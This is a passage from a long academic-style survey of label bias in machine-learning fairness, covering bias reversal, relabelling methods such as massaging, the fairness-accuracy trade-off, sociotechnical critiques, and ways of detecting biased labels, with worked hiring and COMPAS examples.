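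The health programme's data include later illness as well as cost, so the researchers didn't need to simulate true outcomes. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. The second model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The public version of these data is synthetic, made to resemble the hospital's records, so the exact patient counts matter less than the consistent direction of the result.

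The admissions study used the same idea to choose features, replacing the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses. Compared with the embedding models, the resulting model predicted the biased scores less accurately and the original scores more accurately. The test suits this method because the original scores came from officers who were looking for those same qualities.

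### When biased selection reverses the bias

Past bias can also affect which outcomes are recorded, even when every label is correct. For example, a firm learns how well people work only if it hires them, so a prejudiced manager's hiring decisions determine whose performance is recorded. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on such outcomes can favour the group that the manager disfavoured.

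Suppose men and women apply for a job with files that differ only by sex, and each sex divides equally into strong, average and weak candidates, whom the manager can tell apart at interview. Strong candidates have a 90 percent chance of doing well in the job, average candidates 60 percent and weak candidates 30 percent. The manager hires men with at least a 50 percent chance but requires at least 80 percent for women, so the firm hires strong and average men but only strong women. The interview result isn't in the file, so a model has to give all the men one prediction and all the women another. Those predictions depend on which label the developer uses.

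| Label | Training data | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did well in the job | People hired | 75% | 90% |
| Was hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Was hired and did well | All applicants | 50% | 30% |

The true figure is 60 percent for both sexes. The first model overrates everybody because it was trained only on people who interviewed well, and it overrates women more because they had to interview better than men to be hired. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal", and prove that the more prejudiced the manager, the higher the model's predictions for women. The other two models reproduce the prejudice. The third label counts everyone who was not hired as a failure. Rambachan and Roth describe this practice as common in some medical applications, where patients without a test result are counted as healthy.

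The same reasoning applies when prejudice produces more records instead of fewer. If police search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, the searches include more Black people who are carrying nothing, and a model trained on the results learns to predict a lower risk for Black pedestrians.

Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They simulated prejudice by discarding searches according to different thresholds for Black and white people, and withheld the officers' reasons for each stop from the final model. As the prejudice grew, fewer Black people appeared in the riskier half of predictions when the label was whether a search found contraband. More did when the label was whether someone was searched, or when the researchers counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing. The simulation supports the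 theory, but the researchers designed the prejudice to fit it.

The bias reverses only if the decision maker knows something relevant that the file leaves out. If the manager had only the file, the people hired would have the same chance of doing well as everyone else with the same features, so their results would show that chance correctly. The recorded outcome must also be accurate, which it would not be if police planted or ignored evidence. If the developer removes the protected attribute and the other features do not reveal it, the effect can go in either direction.

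A reversed bias is still an error, and it can be costly for the firm. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a model trained on the qualifications of people hired with one trained on the hiring decisions. The model trained on qualifications is better for the firm up to a certain level of prejudice, but beyond that level the model trained on decisions is better.

Another limit appears in the main hiring example, where all 80 people the employer hired were qualified. A model trained on their outcomes would have no examples of failure, so it would predict success for every applicant.

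### Which labels carry the bias over

Training on records most reliably reproduces past bias when the labels record prejudiced decisions, such as whom a firm hired, and the other features reveal group membership or the pattern of those decisions. The effect is even more reliable when the model ranks people, because even a small penalty puts someone behind equally qualified rivals. Training on proxies such as cost or arrest also reproduces bias when the relationship between the proxy and what it is meant to measure differs between groups.

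The claim that training on records reproduces past bias is weakest for accurately recorded outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. Bias can still enter these records through the lender's choice of who received a loan, but it may favour the group that the lender disfavoured.

Many labels combine the two cases. A supervisor's ratings cover only people the firm hired, and the supervisor may also be prejudiced. In the interview example, suppose supervisors record a fifth of the successful women as failures. The model's prediction for women falls from 90 to 72 percent, close to the 75 percent for men. The effects of the two prejudices nearly cancel out, so the model scores men and women almost alike even though the manager and the supervisors both discriminated against women.

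## Objections to defining a fair label as a departure from the record

Where training does carry past bias into a model, Saravanakumar would replace the recorded labels with fair ones. A fair label is defined as whatever a "socially acceptable" correction function produces from the record, and the remedy can be no better than this definition. Critics can raise four objections to the definition, and answering them requires some changes to it.

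### Any model can pass

The earlier warning that a developer could define the fair label as whatever its model predicts applies to any classifier h, however unfair. If the correction function can use a person's features as well as the recorded label, the proof takes two lines:

Let f_c(X, A, Y) = h(X), so that Y_fair = h(X) for every person.

Then P(Y_fair ≠ h(X)) = 0, so no classifier matches the fair labels better than h.

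In Saravanakumar's formula, the function takes only the label as input, but this restriction does not help much. With the label alone, the function that leaves every label unchanged makes model A fair. With the label and the group, there are sixteen possible deterministic functions, and one of them gives every man a 1 and every woman a 0. By that standard, a model that hires all the men and none of the women is perfectly fair. To pick out the 20 wrongly rejected women, the function also needs features, and once it has them, the proof covers every model.

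Saravanakumar means the words "socially acceptable" to exclude such abuses, but also lets practitioners choose the correction and treats its strength as a hyperparameter, a setting that developers usually adjust until they like a model's results. An employer can therefore adjust its standard of fairness until its existing model passes.

Other definitions of fairness have the same weakness. In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) criticise the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. People with very different views can all accept it because it leaves open which features make two people similar.

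Defenders can reply that the institution must fix and justify the correction before anyone trains or tests a model, as Darlington's colleges would have done with k. Once the employer has fixed 200 fair labels, only one of the 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of decisions about its 200 applicants matches them all. Darlington's k is also harder to rig than a correction function because it is a single number that applies to everyone, while a function that uses features can involve a separate choice for each applicant.

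An employer has to give reasons for the function as well as fix it early, since it could announce in advance that it will favour men. People may disagree about those reasons. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, suggest that researchers vary their moral assumptions to see whether their conclusions change. Suppose a correction relabels only m of the 20 qualified women whom the employer rejected. Model A then makes m errors and model B makes 20 − m, so B makes fewer errors whenever m is above 10. Someone who thinks the employer wronged 15 of these women will therefore prefer B, as will someone who thinks it wronged all 20.

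The objection is sound if the formula is meant as a complete definition of fairness, but it does not apply to a particular correction that somebody has published and defended in advance.

### Which people to relabel

A correction by group can set how many women's labels to change without identifying which women's. In the hiring example, 20 of the 70 rejected women are qualified. Relabelling 20 of the 70 at random, as Saravanakumar's gate does on average, corrects only about 5.7 of those 20 wrong labels (20 × 20/70). It misses the other 14.3 and makes 14.3 correct labels wrong, so the file ends up with 28.6 wrong labels on average instead of 20, although men and women now have the same hiring rate.

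Random relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the group's rejections were wrong. That was true in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024), which asked volunteers to rank school students by expected performance from short profiles and compared the rankings with the students' exam results. The rankings labelled 180 boys as failing, but 105 of them had passed. Even there, 75 of every 180 random changes would have made a correct label wrong.

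Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, offer a more careful method called massaging. It changes the labels of people near the boundary between acceptance and rejection:

1. Train a model on the record to score each person's chance of a positive label.
2. List the disadvantaged group's rejected members from the highest score down, and the advantaged group's accepted members from the lowest score up.
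3. Calculate M, the gap in acceptance rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total number of people.
4. Accept the first M people on the first list and reject the first M on the second.
5. Train an ordinary classifier on the new labels.

In the hiring example, M is 0.2 × 100 × 100/200 = 10, so massaging accepts ten more women and ten fewer men, leaving 40 of each hired. The total number of acceptances stays the same because Kamiran and Calders assume that places are limited. The table compares several corrections, counting a label as wrong if it differs from the qualification column.

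| Correction | Women newly accepted | Qualified women among them | Men newly rejected | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Random choice of 20 women | 20 | 5.7 | 0 | 28.6 |
| Massaging, if the scores put qualified women first | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Massaging, if the scores cannot tell the rejected women apart | 10 | 2.9 | 10 | 34.3 |
| The 20 rejected women with the highest scores, if the scores put qualified women first | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

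Even at its best, massaging leaves as many wrong labels as before, because all ten of the men it relabels as rejected are qualified. A model trained on the new labels can still be much better than one trained on the originals. In the earlier case where the file held only sex and qualification and the employer hired 20 of the 50 qualified women, ERM rejected every woman. Massaging would relabel 15 more qualified women as hired and 15 qualified men as rejected, so 35 of the 50 qualified people in each group would have a positive label. Since this is more than half, ERM would select all 100 qualified people.

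Massaging works in that case because the record still ranks qualified women above unqualified ones. But its scores come from a model trained on the same biased record, so they can fail if the employer's bias also depended on other features. In the main example, a model that fits the record perfectly gives all 70 rejected women a score of zero, so the choice among them is random again. Lenders's data suggest that real bias can depend on such features. The volunteers wrongly expected 105 boys to fail, and 66 of these were among the 184 boys with less than two hours of study time. A model trained on the volunteers' guesses would probably score those 184 boys low, so massaging would tend to pass over the group about which the volunteers made the most mistakes.

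Kamiran and Calders's worked example has a related problem, which they do not discuss. Four of five men and two of five women got jobs, so M is 1, and the method accepts a native woman with a high-school education and rejects a non-native man. This equalises the rates for men and women, but it leaves all six native applicants with jobs and none of the four non-native applicants, one of whom had a job before the correction. The two women who remain rejected are both non-native and have university degrees. An example with ten invented applicants cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that when scores learned from a record are used to correct one bias, they can carry another bias into the correction.

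Massaging also assumes that the whole gap between the groups is bias. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, object that differences such as education may explain part of it. The people in the data may also not represent their groups. If women with weaker qualifications are less likely to apply than similar men, the women who do apply will be better qualified on average, and equal hiring rates will still be unfair to them. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, therefore expect massaging to help when labels are wrong but not to recover the fair data when people are missing.

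In massaging, Kamiran and Calders change the labels of people near the boundary because this reduces accuracy on the record only slightly. They decline to guess whom the employer mislabelled, so anyone who uses massaging to answer the objection has to add the claim that borderline rejections are the most likely to be wrong.

*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) instead trains a model on the advantaged group alone and applies it to the disadvantaged group, changing a rejection to an acceptance wherever the model predicts acceptance. In the hiring example, a model trained on the men would learn that the employer hires qualified people, so the method would change the labels of exactly the 20 women. On synthetic data with planted bias, 86.7 percent of its corrections were right, compared with 71.9 percent for a model trained on both groups, but it also changed slightly more labels that had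 been correct. The method assumes that the same features indicate the same ability in both groups, which was false in Cole's example of a test that underrated minority applicants. Sengamedu and Pham call the task ill-posed because nobody knows the unbiased labels in real data.

Another approach looks for individual labels that damage a model. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled a random fifth of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s. They then estimated how much each training image contributed to the model's mistakes on test images. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90 percent of the planted errors and only 0.4 percent of the other images. But it relied on correctly labelled test images, which an employer doesn't have if all its labels come from the same managers.

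The choice of method strongly affects which individuals get a different prediction. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) compared methods that reached similar accuracy and group fairness on five datasets, checking whose predictions each method changed from those of an ordinary model. Of the people whose predictions were changed by at least one method, less than 9 percent had them changed by every method. Chance also affects whose predictions change. On the Adult income data, one method changed an average of 18.9 percent of predictions per run, but only 0.06 percent of people had a changed prediction in all ten runs.

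This is the most serious objection to a correction that uses only group membership. The employer needs evidence about individuals, and the best way to get it may be to review the rejected applications. For new cases, Lenders similarly proposes a classifier that declines to decide when its prediction looks discriminatory and passes the case, with an explanation, to a person. But once an employer can identify the qualified women it rejected, it can cite their qualifications to justify relabelling them and no longer needs a separate idea of departing from the record.

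### A cost in accuracy by definition

Saravanakumar questions the idea that fairness costs accuracy, yet calls the recorded labels "true labels" and describes a fair classifier as one that deviates from them. If the record is the truth, every correction is an error. Kamiran and Calders worked out the smallest possible number of such errors. For a model that starts by copying the record perfectly and then reduces the gap in selection rates,

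accuracy lost = smaller group's share of all people × reduction in the gap

If the smaller group has s members out of n people, changing one member's prediction narrows the gap by 1/s and lowers accuracy by 1/n, so closing each point of the gap lowers accuracy by s/n points. In the hiring example, women are half of the applicants and the gap is 20 points, so closing it lowers accuracy by 10 points, exactly the drop for model B on the hiring column. If women were a tenth of the applicants, closing the same gap would lower accuracy by only 2 points.

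The loss would also be 10 points if the model selected 20 unqualified women instead of the 20 qualified ones. Accuracy on the record therefore measures how far a model departs from the record, not whether the departures are right. Cooper and Abrams make this point about lending in the United States, where lenders wrongly treated qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. They argue that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is "tautological" if accuracy means agreement with unfair decisions. They add that researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" and seldom about the cost of accuracy, so fairness is always the side that needs defending.

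Kamiran and Calders admit that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels are biased. They still measure accuracy against the record because any other standard would require assumptions about who was mislabelled, and would favour methods built on those assumptions. That is a reasonable concern for researchers comparing methods, but it does not make an employer's mistaken rejections correct.

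This objection applies more to Saravanakumar's wording than to the definition itself, since the formula for f_fair already counts errors against the fair labels. Calling the historical labels "recorded" instead of "true" and reporting accuracy on the fair labels would remove most of the problem. In the experiments of *ABCFair*, fairness and accuracy appeared to trade off on biased labels but improved together on less biased ones.

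Some departures from the record cost the decision-maker money. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with repayments after a job loss. If such help is more common in one ethnic group, using ethnicity makes the bank's predictions more accurate. A bank that refuses to use it for moral reasons will make more mistakes about who repays, and relabelling will not recover the money it loses. Saravanakumar's definition does not distinguish this kind of departure from the correction of a mistaken rejection. People who defend a departure like the bank's should say how much it costs and why the loss is worth accepting.

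### Fairness as a property of institutions

Saravanakumar starts from the view that fairness is sociological, then expresses it through a function that produces labels. A sociologist could object that the second step contradicts the first, because fairness belongs to an institution and its history, and labels cannot represent it.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) developed this view within computer science in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Programmers use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that attributing it to a tool within such a system is an "abstraction error". They describe five forms of this error, which they call traps, and two of them bear directly on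 labels.

The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, but the defendant cares whether the judge orders release, bail or detention. Judges follow the scores inconsistently, so a guarantee about the scores may not hold for the decisions. In the hiring example, suppose the employer adopts model B, which recommends 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women, but a manager rejects the 20 women with gaps in employment. The employer then hires 50 men and 30 women, even though the model matches the fair labels perfectly.

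The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the whole meaning of fairness. Discrimination law is largely about procedure. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. A label that records only the outcome is the same in both cases. People also disagree politically about fairness, and Selbst and colleagues argue that writing one view of it into code takes a side without a democratic process.

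Green and Hu argue that much discrimination comes from laws and institutions that favour one group, even if nobody makes a prejudiced decision. They attribute higher reoffending rates among Black Americans to a long history of discrimination, including segregation, police brutality and underfunded public services. On this view, even a perfectly accurate prediction of reoffending can lead a court to punish people for circumstances that injustice created. This objection goes further than the complaint that arrests are a poor proxy for crime, because it implies that even accurate labels would be unfair to use.

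Labels can also change what an institution tries to do. Green and Hu note that a sentence serves several purposes, including deterring others, rehabilitating the offender and delivering just punishment. Developers have good data only on reoffending, which relates to the aim of preventing further crimes by locking people up. Judges who see a risk score may give that aim more weight, and sentencing policy would then change without public debate. A correction function would not prevent this, since it only changes the labels for one of the aims. More recently, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) also draw attention to the political conditions that shape a system's design in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*.

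A defender of fair labels can accept nearly all of this and reply that institutions still have to decide cases. The employer must choose among its 200 applicants this year, whether or not anyone reforms the labour market. Lenders notes that organisations keep adopting automated decisions despite well-known failures, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which false accusations of fraud fell disproportionately on people with immigrant backgrounds. Selbst and colleagues rightly say that the best choice is sometimes not to build a model. But then managers decide instead, and anyone checking their decisions still needs a standard of correct outcomes, for example to establish that the employer missed 20 qualified women.

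Among the critics, Selbst and colleagues do not think avoiding the formalism trap requires giving up mathematical definitions, and Green and Hu regard both procedural and statistical accounts of fairness as necessary but insufficient. The sociological objection therefore refutes the claim that matching the fair labels makes an institution fair, but it does not show that institutions can do without such labels.

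But the need to decide now is a weak defence of any particular label. Selbst and colleagues warn that once developers have built a mathematical definition into a system, people may treat the problem of fairness as solved. An auditor can guard against part of this danger by comparing the fair labels with both the model's predictions and the employer's actual hires. In the case of the manager who overruled model B, only the comparison with actual hires would reveal the 20 missing women.

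## Whether data can show how biased the labels are

If an employer hired 30 women, the hiring column would look the same whether it wrongly rejected 20 other qualified women or only those 30 were qualified and it made no mistakes.

A third possibility is that the labels accurately record a gap between groups that the decision-maker helped to cause. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that sets interest rates as well as approving loans. If the bank charges one group more, people in that group will find their loans harder to repay and will default more often.

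The size of a gap between groups does not show whether biased decisions or real differences caused it. The other columns in the dataset sometimes help, because biased decisions can leave a pattern that real differences would not.

### A fair world behind the record

*How to be fair?* works out what such patterns can reveal. It adapts the idea of construct and observed spaces, starting from a hypothetical fair world in which people's labels satisfy some fairness condition. A biased process then flips some labels or removes some people from the data, and the developer sees only the resulting dataset.

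In the first case, bias flips labels, and men and women in the fair world have the same base rate p. The researchers assume that the chance of a flip depends only on a person's group and fair label. For example, if an employer rejects a third of qualified women at random, no type of woman, however well qualified, can have a recorded hiring rate above two-thirds. This kind of bias therefore makes the affected group's labels harder to predict.

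To make this precise, let t be the chance that a qualified woman has the recorded label 1, and u the chance that an unqualified woman has it. If a share s(x) of the women with features x are qualified, their recorded rate of positive labels is

r(x) = t × s(x) + u × (1 − s(x))

This is an average of t and u, so t must be at least as high as the highest r(x) in the file. The recorded rate for all women is r = tp + u(1 − p), which is at least tp, so p cannot be more than r divided by the highest r(x). The same reasoning about negative labels gives a lower limit:

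1 − (1 − r)/max(1 − r(x)) ≤ p ≤ r/max r(x)

The men's figures give a second range for p. Because p is the same for both groups, some pattern of flips of this kind could have produced the record from a world with equal base rates if and only if the two ranges overlap.

### Two small datasets

The researchers apply the condition to two invented datasets that record each person's sex, degree and label. The table shows how many people of each kind have a positive label, which here means that an employer hired them.

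| | First dataset, men | First dataset, women | Second dataset, men | Second dataset, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Everyone | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
| Possible values of p | 5/7 | 10/37 to 15/37 | 1/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 2/3 |

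In the first dataset, the employer hired every man with a doctorate and no man with only a bachelor's degree. Random label flips would have broken that pattern, so the men's true base rate must equal their recorded rate of 5/7, or 71 percent. The women's highest recorded rate is two-thirds, so flips could have hidden some qualified women, but the women's true base rate is at most 15/37, or 41 percent. The two base rates therefore cannot be equal.

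This conclusion also assumes that being qualified makes a positive label more likely, which is treated as harmless in the proof. Without that assumption, equal base rates could still fit the first dataset if the employer had rejected every qualified woman and hired about 95 percent of the unqualified women. That would be absurd for most employers, but the data alone don't rule it out.

In the second dataset, the ranges overlap from 1/3 to 2/3, so the data could have come from a world with equal base rates and biased labels. But the shared base rate could be anywhere in that range, and different values imply different mistakes in the labels. The table gives one possible history for each of three values.

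| Qualified people in each group of 90 | Mistakes about men | Mistakes about women |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Rejected 10 qualified men | Rejected 20 qualified women |
| 45 | Hired 5 unqualified men | Rejected 5 qualified women |
| 30 | Hired 20 unqualified men | Hired 10 unqualified women |

In all three histories, the employer hired 50 men and 40 women. In the first, it wronged 20 women, while in the third it wronged none and was only more generous to men. The record could also be correct, with base rates that really differ. Data can therefore rule out some explanations, but they seldom identify the right one.

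A corrected model would rank people within each group in the same order under all of these histories. Only the cut-off for each group would change, and the data don't show where to set it.

The condition can also rule out a true explanation. In the main hiring example, the features perfectly predict whom the employer hired, so the ranges shrink to single points, 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women. The condition then rules out equal base rates, although 50 people in each group are qualified. It fails because the employer's mistakes depended on a feature, such as a gap in employment, and not only on sex and qualification. If the file held only sex and qualification, the women's range would be 30 to 50 percent, which includes the men's 50 percent.

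The researchers accept that their conditions are too strict to apply directly to real data. A developer would need to know the exact rate of positive labels for every combination of features. If only a few people share a combination, they might all have positive labels by chance, and that alone would wrongly narrow the range.

### When group is irrelevant given the features

The same researchers use "we're all equal" to mean something different from the equal-groups assumption described earlier. In their version, men and women with the same features have the same chance of a positive fair label. The groups can still have different base rates if, for example, more men have doctorates.

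If flips distort the labels in such a world, the recorded rates for men and women with the same features must lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The first dataset passes this test, because women's hiring rate is two-thirds of men's at every level of education. An employer that judged men correctly and rejected a third of qualified women at random would produce these figures. In that case, 15 of the 37 women were qualified and the employer hired 10 of them. Bias would then explain part of the gap, but 41 percent of women would be qualified, compared with 71 percent of men.

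In the second dataset, men and women are hired at equal rates if they hold a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, but with a master's degree the rates are 67 percent for men and 33 percent for women. The dataset fails because no straight line fits all three points.

So the verdicts on the two datasets are the opposite of those under equal base rates. An analyst has to decide what a fair world looks like before the data can be evidence for or against label bias. The straight-line test also needs at least three combinations of features, because a line always fits two points.

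### When people are missing

People missing from the data are harder to detect than flipped labels. If the chance of staying in the data depends only on group and fair label, selection multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. In Jiang and Nachum's model, a biased labeller changes the odds in the same way, so even if the model fit the data perfectly, we could not tell whether labels were wrong or people were missing.

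*How to be fair?* proves that selection of this kind can explain any recorded gap, even if the base rates are equal. In the hiring record, the odds of being hired are 50 to 50 for men and 30 to 70 for women. Equal base rates would produce these odds if the record represented men correctly but qualified women were only three-sevenths as likely as unqualified women to appear in it.

Even the correct model, which has overcome the bias, can show a gap between groups when an auditor tests it on data that is missing some people. Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men. In each group, half have strong CVs, and 80 percent of those people and 20 percent of the rest are qualified. Half of the qualified women, chosen at random, are then left out of the data.

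| | Women in the population | Women in the file | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CV | 50 | 30 | 80% |
| Weak CV | 50 | 45 | 20% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 44% | |

The model's predictions are right for women with either kind of CV, but they average 44 percent for the women in the file and 50 percent for the men, because the file has lost more women with strong CVs. A developer who forced the averages to be equal on this file would overrate women in the population as a whole. If an unbiased sample of applicants is available, the developer can measure the gap there instead, without knowing who in the sample is qualified.

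### Fairness measures as detectors of bias

Auditors often read a large gap on a fairness measure as a sign of biased data. Hinnefeld and colleagues tested this practice in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018), using six measures, including demographic parity and the two conditions of equalized odds. Their data covered 129,993 Americans, each scored on how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services.

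In one experiment, they kept only the white people and assigned race at random, so that the true rates were equal. In the other, they kept the real records and treated the difference between the groups as legitimate: 54 percent of white people and 12 percent of Black people scored at least 0.5. They then added bias to copies of each dataset. For label bias, they labeled white people positive if they scored at least 0.3, but Black people only if they scored at least 0.7. For selection bias, they sampled high-scoring white people more often than low-scoring ones.

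When the true rates were equal, the model trained on unbiased data scored as the least biased on all six measures. When the true rates differed, even that model scored as substantially biased on every measure, and most of the scores hardly changed after the researchers added label bias. None of the six measures could distinguish bias from a legitimate difference. The researchers could at least compare each result with one from unbiased data, which an auditor usually can't do.

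### How much error would overturn a finding

Even if nobody can measure the label errors, an analyst can ask how many it would take to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* applies this method, called sensitivity analysis, to COMPAS. The researchers call people who reoffended but were not rearrested "hidden recidivists." Their main analysis assumes that police arrest nobody falsely and that the record is correct for Black defendants, so only white defendants can be hidden recidivists. Both assumptions are simplifications, and the researchers show how to drop the second.

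Let N be the share of white defendants with no recorded rearrest, F the share with no rearrest whom COMPAS rated high risk, and α the share who are hidden recidivists. If α is no larger than F or N − F, the true false positive rate lies between two limits:

(F − α)/(N − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ F/(N − α)

The lower limit applies if COMPAS rated all the hidden recidivists high risk, and the upper limit if it rated none of them high risk. The table shows the effect on 100 invented white defendants, including 12 hidden recidivists, with error rates close to the recorded 23 and 48 percent.

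| | Recorded | All 12 rated high risk | All 12 rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 14/60 (23%) | 2/48 (4%) | 14/48 (29%) |
| False negative rate | 19/40 (48%) | 19/52 (37%) | 31/52 (60%) |
| Precision | 21/35 (60%) | 33/35 (94%) | 21/35 (60%) |

The researchers chose an α of 0.12 because it would make white defendants' true reoffending rate equal to the recorded Black rate. Their analysis shows that COMPAS's error rates could remain unequal even if the two groups offended equally. Some people had suggested that the inequality was a by-product of different rearrest rates and might disappear in that case.

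In the recorded data, white defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. Counting white defendants who reoffended without being recorded would narrow the false positive gap only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23 percent of them high risk, and the false negative gap only if it rated more than 52 percent of them high risk. Counting them therefore cannot narrow both gaps. For most ways of dividing them between high and low risk, the true disparities are larger than the recorded ones.

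Small errors in the labels can also overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated for both races. Twenty hidden recidivists would be enough for COMPAS to fail a standard statistical test of calibration if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. If they were spread more evenly, with no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score hidden, 30 would be enough.

Biased labels can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. A risk score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overrate white offenders' risk. But if 1,001 white reoffenders (6.9 percent of all white reoffenders) had escaped arrest, the score could be calibrated. Adjusting it to match the arrest record would then bias it in white offenders' favour.

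Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of analysis and extended it to several problems at once. They found that all 14 standard fairness datasets they examined had proxy labels, missing people, or outcomes that the decision maker's policies could affect. About 60 percent had all three. For a model trained on the Adult income data to satisfy equalized odds, the worst possible gap reached its maximum if 5 percent of labels were wrong and 5 percent of people were missing. Because these limits describe the worst case, they show that the evidence for fairness is weak, but not that the model is unfair.

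Across the datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the least. Demographic parity was robust partly because it doesn't use the label, but its robustness doesn't make it the right measure.

An analyst can narrow the range by making more assumptions. For instance, if the police miss reoffenders at random within each group, the recorded false negative rate equals the true one. But a precise answer based on a false assumption is worse than a wide range, and Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with as few assumptions as possible.

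Researchers can draw some conclusions without knowing the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study cases such as bail, where a court learns whether people reoffend only if it releases them. They can identify the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy exactly only if they assume that people with the same features have the same outcomes on average whether or not the court releases them. Without that assumption, the data give only a range. Even then, if an existing algorithm would not be among the best under any possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct another that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

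### Searching for the wrong labels

Other methods try to find the errors directly. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measures meant to detect label bias, people missing from the data, and proxies for group membership without outside information. They call it preliminary. Since different histories can produce the same data, any such measure must rely on some assumption about what unbiased data would look like.

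The influence functions that Jørgensen and colleagues used to find mislabelled digits estimate how a model's loss on a test image k would change if a training image j had slightly more weight:

influence of j on k = −∇L_k × H⁻¹ × ∇L_j

Here ∇L is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss on an image fastest, and H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. A positive score means that giving the training image more weight would make the test prediction worse, which is a reason to check the training image's label.

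The method was much weaker on chest X-rays. The researchers changed a fifth of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The altered images tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled images scored highly too. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had altered labels. The network was too large for the full calculation, so the researchers used only its last layer, which may partly explain the weaker results. They also chose which labels to change at random. By contrast, if an employer rejected every woman with a gap in employment and used the same labels for testing, the wrong labels would be consistent with each other and look helpful.

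Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, avoid the need for correct test labels. Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to an object, such as a face or a tumour. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the images into five parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four.
2. For each type of label, set a confidence threshold equal to the model's average confidence in that label where annotators used it.
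3. Flag the pixels where the model disagrees with the annotator and its confidence is above the threshold.
4. Compare the share of flagged pixels between groups, and check whether the annotators marked too much or too little.

On a set of 30,000 face images, the researchers shrank the outlines for some of the women. The estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1 percent with no added bias to 9.3 percent when a quarter of their outlines were wrong and 15.0 percent when half were. The rate for men stayed around 3 percent. But when every woman's outline was wrong, the signal weakened, because the model had learned to draw women's outlines that way. The method therefore assumes that enough of a group's labels are right for the model to detect the wrong ones.

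The same experiment shows that a biased test set can hide a growing gap in a model's performance. When the share of wrong outlines for women rose from 50 to 75 percent, the gap measured on the biased test set shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but the gap measured on the correct outlines grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

Disagreement can also have other causes. On a set of skin images with no added bias, the method flagged 13.9 percent for lighter skin and 27.2 percent for darker skin. The annotators may have made more mistakes on darker skin, or lesions on darker skin may have been harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues recommend having experts check some of the images.

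### Evidence from outside the record

Randomised experiments can provide outside evidence. Researchers can send employers applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and compare the replies. A difference is strong evidence that those employers treat the groups differently. But the result is an average for the employers tested, so it doesn't identify which past applicants they wronged. It also cannot show whether arrests or other outcomes are accurate labels.

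Running the same experiment on a trained model gives less information about the labels. In the admissions data of *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, the model trained on the original scores favoured the female version of an application by 0.67 points. By the researchers' formula, raising men's training scores by b points and lowering women's by b adds about 1.82 × b points to the male version's rating relative to the female version's. At b = 0.37, the model would therefore rate both versions equally, although the labels favoured men.

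Researchers can check labels against an independent measurement of the same outcome. For drug offences, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The independent measurement must not share the labels' bias, which is hard to guarantee. In the health programme, for example, both diagnoses and costs depended on how often people saw a doctor.

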